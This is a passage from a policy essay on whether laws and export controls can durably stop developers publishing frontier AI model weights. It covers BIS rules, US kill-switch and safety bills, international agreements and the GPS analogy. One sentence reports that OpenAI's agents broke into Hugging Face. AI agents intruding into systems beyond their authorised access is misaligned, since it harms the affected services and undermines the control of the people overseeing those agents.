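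A regulation applies to many companies at once, so it could in principle solve the problem in the game, but a new administration can easily rescind it. In April 2024 BIS tightened its rules on exporting civilian firearms, with shorter licences and a presumption of denial for a list of "high-risk" countries. The next administration reversed almost all of this from 30 September 2025 (Faucette, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Export Rule*). BIS did keep four new classification codes, which a later government could use.

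Dropping the AI rule was even easier, since BIS only had to announce that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The finding did not restore the control. A developer deciding in January 2025 whether to rely on its rivals' compliance would have been wise to assume a high q.

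A statute is harder to undo because it is harder to pass, and passing one on advanced AI proved difficult in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of both parties proposed bills. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it with his objection alone. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

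Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a more ambitious Senate bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill might let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also debating how to involve federal courts when the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. Court review would make a ban on publishing weights easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. But Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, and the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

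The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, report safety incidents and accept outside review. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills might be ready for a floor vote in December. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 expire with this Congress. The package would also override state laws on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, so a state law can lose its effect without the state's consent.

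Some of these bills could restrict publication more than the 2025 export rule did. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain the ability to suspend or shut them down. Developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Depending on how Congress defined the duty, the law could therefore forbid publishing the weights of any model it covered, even if its sponsors were thinking of runaway agents.

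A statute lowers q, but how much depends on who is president, because the president can decline to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app barred from American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and repeatedly extended that instruction while he sought a deal. Presidents can also keep rules in force after the statute behind them lapses. ECRA's predecessor as the main export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its regulations going under emergency powers until 2018.

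Only an agreement between governments could give both developers in the American and Chinese example a reason to withhold. Publication would be unusually easy to verify, because anyone with an internet connection can see that a company has released a model, whereas inspectors normally have to look for hidden weapons or laboratories. Secret transfers would still be hard to detect, and since nobody can recall published weights, the threat of a penalty would have to deter developers before they publish.

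Existing export arrangements are a poor basis for stable limits on releasing model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski trace the current one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, back to the Western committee that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members agree on lists of items to control, and each applies them through its own laws. They decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block an addition. China does not belong. Even binding treaties can end quickly. After accusing Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left six months later.

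Governments have so far been more willing to endorse openness together than to agree to restrict it. Özcan and colleagues note that 64 signatories, not including the United States or Britain, supported open-source AI for the public in a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Commey reports that the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in China in July 2026 endorsed responsible international open-source communities. China would have to turn away from a policy it promotes abroad before it could join an agreement to keep the best models closed.

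### Instability caused by law itself

Critics argue that legal controls are unstable and also make everything around them less stable. The simplest version of this argument is that developers cannot easily plan around a rule that one administration issues and the next abandons, and each reversal gives them reason to expect another.

How much the risk of repeal matters depends on how long a control has to last. If there is a 20% chance each year that the government drops a control, the chance that the control is still in place is about 33% after five years (0.8^5) and about 89% after six months (0.8^0.5). Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months on most measures, so a control on one model only needs to last about that long. A fairly unstable law could therefore still delay the spread of each new capability, if the government kept a control in place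 for each new generation of models.

An expected ban can also prompt the releases it is meant to prevent. If Congress spent a year debating a ban on publishing weights, a company that wanted its model to become a standard could publish before the ban took effect. The government can avoid this by acting without warning, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. But users then learn they can lose a service overnight, and foreign users have no vote in choosing the officials who decide.

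Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia restored its own system, GLONASS, while Europe and China created new ones, Galileo and BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make even allies build their own systems. They think the problem is worse with AI, because a promise of access would depend on private companies as well as on Washington.

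Galileo also shows how slowly allies can reduce their dependence on an American system. Europe committed to the project in the early 2000s and offered its first general services in December 2016, and European phones still use GPS alongside it. A frontier model goes out of date much faster than a satellite, so a country that wants independence has to keep paying for new models. In the meantime, most allied users will probably keep buying American models, though with less confidence.

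The comparison also fits the June 2026 order better than a control on weights, because most allied hospitals and banks only want hosted access. A government that published its criteria, left hosted access alone and exempted allies could avoid much of the distrust. Washington has not moved consistently in that direction. It repealed the old country tiers, but Holland & Knight point out that under the replacement rule, chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

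Distrust also increases demand for models that Washington can't switch off. In the release game, this raises the reward for a foreign developer that publishes, perhaps from 4 to 5, because customers who give up on American services want models they can download. National Law Review reports that Singapore's national model, SEA-LION, now uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models as its base. South Korea reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national programme for relying on components that others had trained. Both governments had to choose whose models to depend on, though neither was necessarily responding to American export controls.

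American open-weight models still underlie more than a third of the national AI projects that start from an open model, according to National Law Review. If an American law stopped companies from publishing strong new models, those projects would eventually need another base, and most of the alternatives are Chinese. Supporters of such a law could reply that it only needs to cover models above a high danger threshold, which few national projects require. That is a good reply as long as Chinese developers don't publish models above the threshold themselves.
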